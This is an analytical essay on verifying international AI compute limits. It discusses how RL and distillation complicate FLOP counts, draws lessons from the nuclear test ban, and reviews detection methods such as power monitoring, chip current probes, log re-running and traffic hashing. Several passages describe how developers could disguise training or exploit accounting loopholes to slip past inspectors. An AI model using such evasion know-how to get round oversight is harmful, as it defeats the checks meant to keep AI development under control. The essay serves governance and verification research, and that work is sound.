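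Progress across the industry sped up at about the time developers turned to RL. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on a similar index of its own rose 90 percent faster from April 2024 than before. It also finds that METR's measure of how long a task AI can complete grew 40 percent faster from October 2024. The October date fits RL better than the April one, since OpenAI presented o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* adds that the clearest gains are in programming and mathematics, where a program can check answers and RL is easiest to apply. The speed-up may be smaller in other areas.

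Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* points out that the same number of operations has different effects at different stages of training. The MIRI draft partly accounts for this by setting a lower compute limit for post-training. An earlier MIRI study, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), used pretraining compute as its proxy for risk and said that future agreements might also have to cover post-training or inference.

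In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that laboratories adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and cross each one only when they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Anthropic's chief science officer welcomed the idea in the company's reply, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), but pointed out that the loss "does not depend on" the RL stage. A limit on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

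Kaplan also expects that a limit on pretraining would push companies to put more effort into RL. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on his article, says he considers RL more likely to make models behave in ways people did not intend. Anthropic has evidence that flaws in its RL tasks contributed to some recent incidents. If he is right, leaving RL out of a limit weakens it and steers developers toward the riskier method. Leaving out only the generation of attempts would have a similar but milder effect, because developers could then generate as many as they liked and train on the best ones.

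### Text written by another model

Similar problems arise when the training material comes from a different model. In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, usually stronger model, the teacher. Suppose the teacher has 400 billion parameters and took 4 × 10^25 FLOP to train. It generates 0.8 trillion tokens, and the developer trains a student with 20 billion parameters on them.

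| What officials count | Total FLOP |
|---|---|
| the student's updates | 9.6 × 10^22 |
| the updates and the writing of the data | 7.4 × 10^23 |
| the updates, the writing, and the teacher's own training | 4.1 × 10^25 |

The largest total is more than 400 times the smallest, and only the smallest is under the post-training limit. None of the totals includes the student's pretraining.

The MIRI draft doesn't specify which to use. Its definition of a training run never mentions data from other models. "Data generation" appears only in a separate definition of the research methods the treaty would restrict. A developer could therefore argue that running the existing teacher model was ordinary inference, and that only the student's training fell under Article IV.

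European guidance is more detailed. In the annex to its guidelines, the European Commission (2025) tells developers to count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities when checking whether the model exceeds the threshold for systemic risk. This includes compute used to produce model-generated data that is not publicly accessible, even if the data is later discarded. If a model writes 100 samples and the developer trains on the best ten, the developer must count the compute for all 100. Under this rule, the RL run that kept a tenth of its attempts would come to 4.2 × 10^23 FLOP.

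Developers need not count the compute used for:

- writing synthetic data that is publicly accessible
- training the teacher in distillation
- training auxiliary models, such as the reward models that grade attempts
- tests and evaluations that do not improve the model
- failed experiments and research whose only product is what people learned from it

The European total for the student in the example is 7.4 × 10^23 FLOP if the teacher's text is private and 9.6 × 10^22 if it is public. The Commission treats the two differently because it may be impossible to tell public synthetic text from other public text. But a developer could have a teacher generate the data, put it online, and argue that the compute used to generate it no longer counts. That would matter little under a disclosure law but a lot under a ban.

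The annex exempts the compute used to train a reward model but doesn't mention the compute used to run it. The general rule suggests that running it counts. A second, narrower definition, for models that do not pose systemic risk, covers only compute "directly contributing to parameter updates". A developer could plausibly read this as excluding the compute used to generate RL attempts, so the same run may have two different compute totals under one document.

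Lawyers have already interpreted the distillation rule in different ways. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) tells clients that a distilled model's compute includes the compute used to train the teacher model. That reading is hard to reconcile with the annex's exemption for training the teacher model.

Erben and colleagues would exclude more than the Commission does. They see synthetic data as similar to human-written text, since anyone can reuse it to train another model, and would leave out the computing used to generate it even when the data is private. They concede that this fits poorly with the AI Act, which lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count. The case for excluding it is weaker under a ban, because a developer who uses 6.4 × 10^23 FLOP to generate text in order to train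 one model has used that computing to develop the model, even if others could use the text later.

Sometimes a developer cannot calculate how much compute outside models used to produce its training data. When AllenAI, an American research institute, trained its 405-billion-parameter Tülu model to prefer better answers, outside models wrote some of the candidate answers and a model such as OpenAI's GPT-4o graded them. OpenAI has not published GPT-4o's size, so AllenAI could not multiply it by the number of tokens to estimate the compute. A treaty could solve this by requiring anyone who sells access to a model to state the FLOP it uses per token.

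Another objection is that whether generating text counts would depend on what happens to the text afterwards. A company might answer customers' questions in January and decide in June to train on the answers. Declaring the January computing illegal would be unfair. Officials could instead leave it lawful, add it to the total in June before the training starts, and refuse permission to train if the sum exceeds the limit.

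### Counting a model's whole ancestry

The most complete solution would be to count every computation in a model's ancestry. The total for a new model would include the training of any model it started from, any model that wrote part of its data, the models that wrote data for those models, and so on. A developer could then not lower the total by dividing work among companies, stages or teachers. The student in the example would be far above the limit because its total would include its teacher's 4 × 10^25 FLOP.

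Models have written a lot of the text now online, so a small model trained on recent web pages will almost certainly have seen some output from a model trained with 10^25 FLOP or more. If a rule adds the larger model's full training compute to the smaller model's total whenever the data includes any such text, the limit cannot distinguish a student's project from a leading laboratory's flagship model.

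One version of the rule deals with this by setting a cut-off date of September 2021, when far less of the web was model-generated. Developers who start from random parameters and train only on material that provably existed before that date need not trace anything further. They must account for the computing behind anything newer. This rule is clear, but a model trained only on the exempt material would lack information about the years since. A developer who wanted to use a newspaper article from 2025 would have to find out whether a chatbot had helped to write it.

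Dividing the teacher's training compute among its outputs doesn't work well either. If the teacher in the example had generated 10^15 tokens in total, the student's 0.8 trillion would be 0.08 percent of them, and only 3.2 × 10^22 FLOP would count toward the student. The more a teacher was used, the less of its compute would count toward each student, though each would learn just as much from the same text.

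Erben and colleagues doubt that any such division could be accurate. Auditors struggle to tell whether a dataset contains synthetic text, let alone which model wrote it. Even with perfect records, nobody knows how to convert the improvement from a teacher's data into a share of the teacher's training compute. In the *s1* experiment, for example, the training of the Google model that supplied the worked reasoning surely contributed to the experiment's success, but any figure for how much of that training to count would be arbitrary.

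A treaty could more easily ignore text that a developer finds on the web and count only the writing and grading that the developer orders for a particular model, since these leave bills and logs. This would miss the computation used to train the teacher model. If negotiators want to stop people from copying abilities out of models above the limit, they would do better to restrict distillation from those models directly than to try to account for it in FLOP.

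### Models that learn while in use

Counting also assumes that a training run ends. A model that learned from its users every day would have no final total, and its ordinary work would also be training data.

As of late 2026, there is little public evidence that developers continuously update any leading model's parameters while customers use it. Instead, they appear to train copies further and release them as new versions. In a comment under backslashN's note, the forum writer Vladimir Nesov infers from the published loss curves that OpenAI and Anthropic are probably continuing to pretrain existing models, and guesses that Anthropic's Fable 5.2 is a further-trained Fable 5.0. Continued training makes it harder to say when a run has ended, as Erben and colleagues had expected, but each version still has a release date and a total for training compute.

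If a model learned continuously, its FLOP would be easy to calculate, but it would be hard to decide which of them to count. Suppose a 20-billion-parameter model writes 10 billion tokens a day for customers, and each night the developer trains it on a tenth of them. Each nightly update takes 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP, so the updates alone would reach the post-training limit of 10^23 in more than two years. Writing the day's answers takes another 4 × 10^20 FLOP. If all the answers counted too, the model would reach the limit in about six months, mostly through work it would have done anyway. Counting the updates and only the answers used for training gives about 20 months, which seems the fairest of the three.

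Some systems learn in a looser sense by saving notes and reading them later. Their parameters stay the same, so this doesn't count as a training run under the MIRI definition, however much the systems improve.

### Is there a point like k = 1?

The zero-yield standard needs no yield limit because k = 1 marks a change in the process itself. If RL had a similar point, a treaty could use it instead of counting operations.

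The reinforcement learning loop resembles a chain reaction in one respect: the model's attempts change the model that produces the next attempts. But the growth has not been explosive in experiments so far. In the formula from *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, success rises smoothly with RL compute, at a rate that depends mainly on how much data the model was pretrained on. This is only modest evidence against sudden jumps, because fitting a smooth formula already assumes there are none.

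A better candidate is the point at which RL gives a model a new ability. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden*, a reply to the philosopher Toby Ord, argues that RL can let a model do some tasks that it previously could not do with any amount of inference compute. This is a change in kind for those tasks, but it happens at a different time for each one, and the developer finds out only by testing.

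Even for one task, the change is gradual, with no point at which learning switches on. RL needs at least one successful attempt to reinforce. A model that succeeds 1 percent of the time has a 47 percent chance of at least one success in 64 attempts, since 1 − 0.99^64 ≈ 0.47. If it succeeds 0.01 percent of the time, the chance is 0.6 percent. More attempts, easier practice tasks or a better base model all raise this chance.

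RL has one sharp boundary, between the steps that leave the parameters unchanged and the step that updates them. An inspector with access to the code could identify it as exactly as a physicist can identify k = 1. But even the smallest fine-tuning job crosses this boundary, and crossing it causes no dramatic change. Updating the parameters is therefore closer to fission than to supercriticality, because fission also occurs in a lump of plutonium on a shelf, and nobody proposes to ban it there.

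Something closer to supercriticality could occur if AI systems improved the methods for training their successors, and each generation improved them more than the last. Kaplan writes that developers must avoid such self-improvement without human oversight, and Lorica reports that Pachocki expects a possible burst of better training algorithms, developed partly by AI, as early as 2027. But the multiplication factor k would then describe a company's whole research programme, so no single training run would have a k to measure. A run's FLOP count might even fall as the methods improved.

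## How much can be achieved by the work a ban permits?

A limit on FLOP leaves developers free to look for better ways to train models below it. The test ban left weapons scientists a similar freedom, and they have had three decades to find out how much they can do without nuclear explosions.

### How American laboratories replaced tests

Until 1992 American weapons designers relied on what Péczeli and Goodwin call the "cut-and-try" method. They built a device, exploded it and saw whether it worked. The United States did this 1,030 times. A test could show that a warhead had a fault without showing the cause. After one type of warhead failed badly in a test, its designers raised the yield to make the next test succeed, but they never learned what had gone wrong. Scientists corrected the flaw only years later, without a nuclear test.

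They did so with the tools of stockpile stewardship, the programme that replaced testing. Its scientists study the stages of a nuclear explosion separately. To study the implosion, they detonate mock warheads with another metal in place of the plutonium. Subcritical experiments show how real plutonium behaves, and the lasers of the National Ignition Facility produce fusion on a tiny scale. Computer programs combine the results into a simulation of a whole explosion, which scientists check against the records of old tests. The simulations needed computers more than a million times faster than those of 1995, and in the 1990s nobody knew whether industry could build them. The programme has cost tens of billions of dollars.

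The laboratories certify a warhead by comparing a margin with an uncertainty. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a warhead's primary must yield at least 5 kilotons to set off the second stage, and that scientists expect 8 kilotons in the worst conditions, which leaves a margin of 3. The warhead passes comfortably if the calculations could be wrong by 1 kiloton, but if they could be wrong by 3, the laboratory has to improve its calculations or modify the warhead. Engineers approve suspension bridges in much the same way, because they don't test a finished bridge by loading it until it breaks.

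By July 2019 the US government had certified its arsenal without nuclear tests for 23 years in a row. The National Academies supported this approach in 2002, and in 2012 they found the country better able to maintain its weapons than "at any time in the past".

Some veterans of the test programme disagree. John Hopkins and David Sharp, two retired Los Alamos scientists, wrote in 2018 that the scientific basis for certification was eroding and that only new tests could check it. Their objection is hard to refute completely, because nobody has exploded a certified warhead to see whether it works. Goodwin also led the certification of Livermore's weapons, so he is partly judging his own work. But he was also a test designer on five nuclear tests, and the laboratories' directors have reached the same conclusion as Goodwin year after year.

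The laboratories are less certain about new designs. Livermore's director, Bruce Tarter, told the Senate in 1997 that the laboratories probably could not certify an entirely new warhead without testing it. A design close to tested ones is easier to certify. In the 2000s, officials in charge of the arsenal were confident that they could rely on past tests to field a replacement warhead, but Congress stopped funding it before they could show this.

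### India's objection and the American reply

India had predicted in 1996 that the treaty would let advanced states keep improving their weapons. That January its ambassador in Geneva, Arundhati Ghose, said that developing new warheads or refining old ones with "innovative technologies" would violate the spirit of a test ban. Acronym's *A Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1997) records that India wanted explicit language against such improvements and a timetable for nuclear disarmament. India got neither, and in June Ghose announced that it would not sign, because it could not accept limits on its own capability while others refused to give up their weapons.

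John Holum, the director of the US arms control agency, had given the American answer in the same week as Ghose's January speech. He said that without tests the nuclear powers could not "pursue confidently" ideas such as X-ray lasers powered by nuclear explosions, weapons designed to produce stronger electromagnetic pulses, or "micro-nukes" with very small yields. He had a practical reason to stress this, because the United States had recently announced its subcritical experiments and other delegations were suspicious.

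Both had a point. Tarter's doubts support Holum, since a military that cannot trust a new warhead is unlikely to rely on it. But the director of Sandia, another weapons laboratory, told the Senate in 1999 that many previously tested designs could be turned into weapons with new military uses without further tests. Two laboratory officials concluded that the treaty, as the United States explained it, banned neither new weapons nor improvements to old ones.

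This freedom most benefits a state with a long test record and money for large facilities. India had set off only one nuclear device, in 1974, so it had very little data to check a simulation against. India also wanted to keep its own options open, and it tested again in May 1998, but other governments shared its complaint. When the UN General Assembly adopted the treaty by 158 votes to 3, many states criticised the treaty for not adequately banning non-explosive tests or improvements to weapons.

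### What secret small tests could add

A state willing to cheat could do more. According to the 2012 National Academies report, it might hide explosions of up to a few kilotons in some parts of the world, but at most a few hundred tons at well-monitored sites. Russia and China would be the most capable of this. A country with less experience would have trouble predicting the yield and how well the test would be hidden.

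The report found that hydronuclear tests, which have much smaller yields, had little value for the United States. They might help Russia somewhat to maintain or modernise its weapons but, according to the report, were unlikely to give it new strategic capabilities beyond its past test experience. The benefit to China was unclear because it had carried out no such tests during the Cold War.

Péczeli and Goodwin agree that the military value of small tests is "at most very limited". They describe the opposing argument, that such tests could give Russia more confidence in very low-yield weapons and help China fit several warheads on one missile, and reply that neither would deprive the United States of its ability to retaliate. Their reply is about the balance of power. It doesn't settle how much a tester would learn, and some of the relevant evidence is secret.

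The permitted work has therefore preserved old weapons very well and allowed modest changes to them, but it is doubtful whether it can support designs that differ greatly from tested ones. Even a country that conducted small tests without being caught would probably not achieve much more.

### Small experiments in AI

AI developers also use small experiments to predict large ones. They train a series of small models, fit a formula like DeepMind's to the errors, and extend it to a size they have not tried. This lets them reject a bad method before spending millions of dollars on it. Kaplan calls the error an excellent research tool for this reason.

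Under the MIRI draft, a team could keep 16 H100 chips in an unmonitored room. At full speed, the chips would complete a training run of 10^20 FLOP in under two hours, so the team could carry out about a hundred such experiments in a week. Together they would use 10^22 FLOP, 1 percent of the largest permitted run.

The team's findings would be more useful than a weapons laboratory's simulation results, because the laboratory cannot legally confirm its predictions at full scale. An AI developer can apply a new method in a permitted run just below 10^24 FLOP, though that run may need approval, and then test and sell the resulting model.

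Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements help little or even do harm in small training runs, and become valuable only in large ones. In his hypothetical example, a method cuts the computing needed by a factor of 1.1 at 10^20 FLOP and by a factor of 4 at 10^25. A real example is the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. Its advantage over the design it replaced grows with scale, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. A ban on large runs would therefore make some improvements harder to discover, and part of their benefit would appear only above the limit.

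### What a fixed limit is worth after three years

Algorithmic efficiency is usually measured by how much less computing a developer needs to reach the same capability. To compare models that have taken different tests, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put them on a common scale. They assume that a model's score on a test follows

score = σ(α × (C − D)),

where C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, α is how sharply the score changes, and σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50 percent. They fitted this formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests, and estimate that the computing needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year.

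If that continued, a fixed limit of 10^24 FLOP would be worth

10^24 × 6^t

of today's FLOP after t years. After one year, a developer at the limit could match a run of 6 × 10^24 today. After two years it would be 3.6 × 10^25, and after three 2.2 × 10^26.

The threefold rate that Scher and colleagues use comes from a study of pretraining between 2012 and 2023. The MIRI Technical Governance Team's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates a rate of 16-fold to 60-fold per year for 2023 to 2025, with post-training included.

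| Yearly gain in efficiency | 10^24 FLOP after one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3 × 10^24 | 9 × 10^24 | 2.7 × 10^25 |
| 6-fold | 6 × 10^24 | 3.6 × 10^25 | 2.2 × 10^26 |
| 16-fold | 1.6 × 10^25 | 2.6 × 10^26 | 4.1 × 10^27 |
| 60-fold | 6 × 10^25 | 3.6 × 10^27 | 2.2 × 10^29 |

The highest rates look doubtful as a general trend. A commenter on the forum version of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* points out that they depend mainly on Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. The developers of these models are widely thought to have used a lot of computing to make up for inefficient methods, which made the models easy to match later with much less computing. Even so, officials enforcing a ban would want to know how soon a small legal run could match a large older model, and it may match an inefficient one very soon.

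Recent evidence from Anthropic also suggests that algorithms matter a lot. Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress had accounted for most of the recent growth in capabilities. Anthropic disclosed that most of its 2026 models, including some that had advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish concluded that a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would miss some capable models. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 FLOP for regulating large developers, although McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors.

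On the forum LessWrong, backslashN called the disclosure really bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring computing. That is partly right, but a reply noted that the disclosure covered only most of the models, so the strongest ones may have used more. Also, 10^26 FLOP is still a hundred times the MIRI limit. At a sixfold yearly gain, legal runs would take about two years and seven months to close that gap.

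The calculation also assumes that a ban would not affect the rate of progress. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, model investment in computing as a source of better algorithms, so slower growth in computing also slows algorithmic progress. Kaplan likewise calls computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. But the MIRI draft limits the size of each run, and developers could still use thousands of monitored chips for smaller permitted experiments, so the slowdown might be smaller than the limit suggests.

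AI systems that help with research could, by contrast, speed up efficiency gains. In November 2026 METR found that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year before, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). If efficiency gains sped up by the same factor, a sixfold yearly gain would become 36-fold, since two years' progress would fit into one. The finding is uncertain because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and much of it had several plausible interpretations, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses.

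### More computing for each answer

A developer can also improve a finished model's answers by letting it reason for longer or try several times. This is inference, so it doesn't count towards a limit on training. By the usual formula, a model with 20 billion parameters that makes 64 attempts at a problem, each 50,000 tokens long, uses about 1.3 × 10^17 FLOP. One H100 at full speed could do that in a little over two minutes.

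OpenAI's early reasoning models show how much this can add when developers combine it with reinforcement learning. Like o3, o1 had almost the same pretraining loss as GPT-4o, according to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's article. But on Ho and colleagues' scale, GPT-4o scores 1.77 and o1 scores 2.28. The best models gained about 0.55 points a year on that scale, so the difference equals roughly 11 months of progress. The comparison does not separate the effect of longer reasoning from the effect of the training that taught o1 to use it.

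The gains from extra inference are limited. In the experiment with *s1*, longer reasoning added less than seven percentage points, and making many attempts at a problem helps only if somebody can recognise the right answer. But developers keep finding better ways to use inference, and each one increases what people can do with models that already exist when a ban begins.

Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that if inference were dangerous only at a very large scale, dangerous amounts might be possible only in data centres that inspectors already monitor. Inspectors would then have to check what the chips were doing even when nobody was training a model. Smaller amounts of inference would be much harder to control, because a model that takes 10,000 or more chips to train may run on just a few.

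### Lowering the limit

Governments could lower the limit each year to keep pace with algorithms. At a sixfold yearly gain, these limits would hold capability constant:

| Years after the start | Limit | Time for 16 H100s to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 FLOP | 730 days |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP | 122 days |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^22 FLOP | 20 days |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^21 FLOP | 3.4 days |

After three years the limit would be below 10^22 FLOP. The MIRI draft now requires no permission for training runs under that size. MIRI chose that figure so that hobbyists would not break the rules by accident.

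The permitted number of unmonitored chips would have to fall as well. To ensure that reaching the limit outside a monitored facility still took two years, the allowance would have to be less than half an H100's worth of computing power after the second year, and less than a good gaming card's after the third. Barnett thinks governments could probably no longer control AI by restricting computing power if one consumer chip were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

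Lower limits would also be harder to enforce in data centres. MIRI notes that a run of 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 chips is much easier to notice than one of 10^24 FLOP on 1,000 chips. Each reduction in the limit would prohibit more of the useful work that law-abiding developers do, and inspectors would have to find smaller violations.

### Restricting research

The MIRI draft is meant to avoid this by slowing algorithmic progress. Scher and colleagues would prohibit research that advances AI towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. They worry about sudden jumps as well as steady yearly progress. By one estimate, the transformer alone cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of progress at the old rate of threefold a year. Scher and colleagues also fear that somebody might find an approach unlike today's that needs far less computing.

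The restriction would leave developers fewer new methods, and in monitored runs they could use only methods on the approved list. Governments would look for secret work through intelligence agencies, interviews with researchers and protection for whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute. A government that recruited many of the best of these people for a secret project might find it hard to conceal their absence from public work.

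That argument is reasonable for large projects but weaker for small teams. Work on an idea produces no signal comparable to the seismic waves from a nuclear test, and a few people could test the idea on 16 unmonitored chips. Barnett adds that researchers could move to countries that refuse inspections, and that governments may not admit inspectors to classified laboratories, whether or not any forbidden work takes place there. Some improvements depend on scale, which helps enforcement because a hidden team with few chips would struggle to discover them.

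Critics may also object that tracking scientists gives governments dangerous powers. Scher and colleagues accept that risk, but argue that an unrestrained race is worse because it could leave control of superintelligence with perhaps one to ten people. They suggest narrow legal powers and international oversight, and note that the United States already restricts the publication of nuclear research. Their argument will persuade people who think superintelligence is near, but those who doubt it would see a definite loss of freedom to guard against a danger that may not arrive.

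The restriction on research would also hinder useful work. Scher and colleagues want exceptions for specific applications and hope for negligible harm outside AI, but they admit that the restriction may have to be fairly broad within the field. As with the draft's exceptions for large runs, officials would have trouble separating work on a medical model from work on a general one. The nuclear powers refused even to strengthen the language against weapons improvements in the test ban's preamble, whereas this draft would make comparable research illegal.

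The most serious difficulty is that AI systems may do the research themselves. Barnett acknowledges that interviews with scientists would then reveal much less. Inspectors could search inference for signs of AI research, but they would have to closely monitor work that the draft otherwise allows. Barnett proposes stopping development before such systems exist. METR's finding about Anthropic suggests that governments may not have long to do that.

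### Accepting erosion to buy time

A simpler treaty could leave research unrestricted and accept that its compute limit will weaken as training methods improve. If training efficiency tripled each year, a legal run of 10^24 FLOP would match a current run of 10^26 FLOP after about four years and two months. That would take about two years and seven months at a sixfold yearly gain, or 13 months at a 60-fold gain. Governments could use the time to build inspection systems and fund safety research.

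Barnett is less optimistic, and thinks that restraining progress for more than a few months would probably require some limits on research. The disagreement is partly about what the treaty is meant to prevent. Small legal models would start improving immediately, even if they took years to catch up with the largest ones. A treaty meant to prevent any further progress would therefore fail almost at once, while one meant only to prevent models better than today's best would last longer.

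Scher and colleagues think even a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, but they doubt it would be long enough to solve how to make superintelligence safe. A treaty that accepted erosion would also need regular tests of models trained just below the limit, because efficiency estimates vary too widely for anyone to set a reliable expiry date.

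## Could inspectors tell a forbidden run from permitted computing?

A government could accept every definition in a treaty and still train a forbidden model if nobody could tell what its chips were doing. Even if the owner has declared the site and inspectors know where the chips are, the inspectors still have to find out whether the chips are training a model or only running one, and how large any training run is.

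### What a large run shows from outside

According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites can reliably find data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, mainly by their cooling equipment. That is enough power for roughly 10,000 H100s, which at 30 percent of top speed would reach the MIRI limit of 10^24 FLOP in about four days. A thousand H100s would take 39 days and draw only about one megawatt, so satellites can't reliably find clusters of the size MIRI wants to control. Scher and Thiergart also doubt that satellite images can distinguish AI data centres from other data centres.

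Inspectors inside the building can count the chips and look at the cables. Thousands of chips on a very fast network could be used for a large pretraining run, but also for reinforcement learning or answering customers' questions. The chip count gives only an upper bound on what the site could have trained.

A meter on the building's power supply gives inspectors some further evidence. During pretraining the chips all compute at once and then pause to exchange results, so the site's power use rises and falls about once a second. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) looked for this rhythm in a simulated data centre in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*. From five minutes of readings they detected at least 96 percent of undisguised runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. Against the most effective disguise they tried, they caught 87 percent of runs within a day. In a small experiment,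 that disguise nearly doubled the computing needed for training. Companies keep power measurements of whole sites secret, so nobody outside knows how well the method would work on a real data centre.

Permitted fine-tuning produces a similar rhythm, and servers that process prompts in large batches may too. The meter also doesn't show how large a run is. An alarm would justify a visit to a site that claims to do only inference, but it would mean very little at a site permitted to train below 10^24 FLOP.

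### Measuring individual chips

A probe around the power cable of a single chip is the nearest AI equivalent of the neutron detectors Kimball proposed for nuclear test sites. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) made five-second recordings of the current drawn by an H200, a successor to the H100, as it ran 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. A classifier sorted the recordings into training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, even for models that were not in its training data.

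The step that updates the parameters stood out most, so a probe can distinguish training from inference without access to the code. However, it would also detect even the smallest fine-tuning job.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) took the opposite approach. A verifier with temporary access to a chip records the current it draws during permitted work and later treats anything different as suspicious. In tests on one chip, this flagged at least 99.9 percent of the intervals that contained training, including disguised training, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, 1,000 chips would produce about 2,700 false alarms a day, so inspectors would have to combine readings from many chips. If the reference recordings are unreliable, the check can also miss training without any sign that something is wrong.

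Both experiments used a single chip, and Kimpson's model had only 168 million parameters. Probes on every chip would also worry the site's owner because, as Gargiulo and Kulp note, researchers have used similar physical signals to recover model designs and the text that users typed.

### Logs and repeated samples

Developers know roughly how large their runs are, so inspectors could start with the logs. Erben and colleagues suggest asking for two estimates of a run's size, one calculated from the chips and their hours of use, the other from the parameters and tokens. Honest estimates can differ by a factor of two, so they treat only a gap of more than ten times as evidence of false reporting. That threshold is far too loose for a limit of 10^24 FLOP, since a developer who declared 6 × 10^23 might have used twice as much.

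Cloud companies can supply records, separate from the developer's own logs, of how many chips a customer rented, how the network connected them and for how long. These records suggest whether the customer was training a large model, and they put an upper bound on its size. Regulators could use both the logs and the cloud records now, and summaries of them reveal little about a developer's methods. But logs can be false, and cloud records are weaker evidence when the cloud company and the AI developer are the same firm.

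Inspectors can test the logs by repeating part of the work. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) describes a procedure in which the developer keeps regular checkpoints along with the data and code. Inspectors pick two neighbouring checkpoints at random, repeat the training from the earlier one, and check whether the result roughly matches the later one. A match is good evidence of the type of training, the model's design and the data. With enough samples, matches also support the declared size.

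True logs can still be incomplete. To show that the chips did nothing else, inspectors have to account for their time:

chip-hours accounted for = declared FLOP / (peak FLOP per chip-hour × utilisation),

where utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips reach. An H100 can perform about 3.6 × 10^18 FLOP an hour, so at 40 percent utilisation 1,000 of them perform about 10^24 FLOP in 30 days. If the declared work explains 90 percent of their time, the remaining tenth is enough for 10^23 FLOP, MIRI's whole limit for post-training. With 5,000 chips over three months, the unexplained tenth would be 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP, which is more than MIRI allows for a new model.

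Baker and colleagues accept that such methods suit agreements in which a small share of undeclared computing is not a major concern. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) found that power readings alone limit the amount of undeclared computing only weakly, though re-running the declared work tightens the limit.

In 2024 Scher and Thiergart estimated that re-running a developer's work to check it was one to five years away. This requires the developer's parameters, data and code, so both governments would have to trust the data centre that repeats the work not to leak them. Cryptographic proofs might eventually confirm a run without revealing it, but *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) measures their overhead only for inference, a light form of fine-tuning and small-scale training. Some AI chips can hide a computation from their owner and certify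 what they ran. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), this does not yet work for jobs that use several chips, while frontier runs use hundreds or thousands.

### Network traffic

In one common pretraining method, groups of chips work on different data and share their corrections to the parameters after every step. For a model with 20 billion parameters, at two bytes each, a full set of corrections is 40 gigabytes. A token of text sent to a user takes about 200 bytes with its packaging, so 40 gigabytes would carry about 200 million tokens.

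Scher and Thiergart propose to use this difference. A site would divide its chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones between groups. The groups could run models that answer questions in text, but could not be combined efficiently for a large pretraining run. Inspectors could confirm the arrangement without reading any code, and Scher and Thiergart think it feasible within a year. But it would hamper services that handle images or video, and it may stop working if developers learn to train with less communication between chips.

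Inspectors would learn more by reading the traffic between servers. A tap might collect 100 gigabytes a second, enough to fill a one-terabyte disk in ten seconds, so it could store only samples. Baker and colleagues write that nobody yet knows how to tell from such samples whether the chips ran only the declared code. The samples could also contain model parameters and users' data.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a device, not yet built, that would reveal much less to the verifier. It would compute a hash, a short digital fingerprint, of everything that enters or leaves the data centre. The verifier would keep the hashes and could later require the owner to submit the matching data to a secure facility for checking. If a fraction p of the records is false, k random checks find at least one false record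 with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. For example, if 0.1 percent of the records are false, 3,200 checks have a 96 percent chance of finding at least one. The device would not record traffic between chips inside the building, which contains most of the evidence of training.

### Why reinforcement learning is harder to recognise

RL weakens nearly all of these signals because the chips spend most of their time generating attempts, as *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports. Developers typically generate them with the same software that serves customers, according to *Jet-RL* (2026). In the run that *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes, a small group of machines updated the parameters while a larger group generated the attempts. An inspector who measured only the larger group would see something very like a chatbot service. Other developers alternate between the two jobs on the same chips, as in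 *RollVerify* (2026), so there is no single RL pattern for inspectors to look for.

Customers' requests arrive in bursts that the company can't control, whereas an RL developer launches the attempts and decides their order, as *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) sets out. The machines that write the attempts also need new parameters after each update, which a service with a fixed model would not. For the 20-billion-parameter model, each update means another 40 gigabytes for every copy. Someone could test whether these differences are reliable, but neither Gargiulo and Kulp nor Kimpson recorded any RL.

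Re-running is also a weaker check when the model writes its own data during training. Inspectors can make a fake pretraining log much harder to produce by requiring a random order for the data, but Baker and colleagues point out that this does not work for model-written data, because later data depends on earlier updates.

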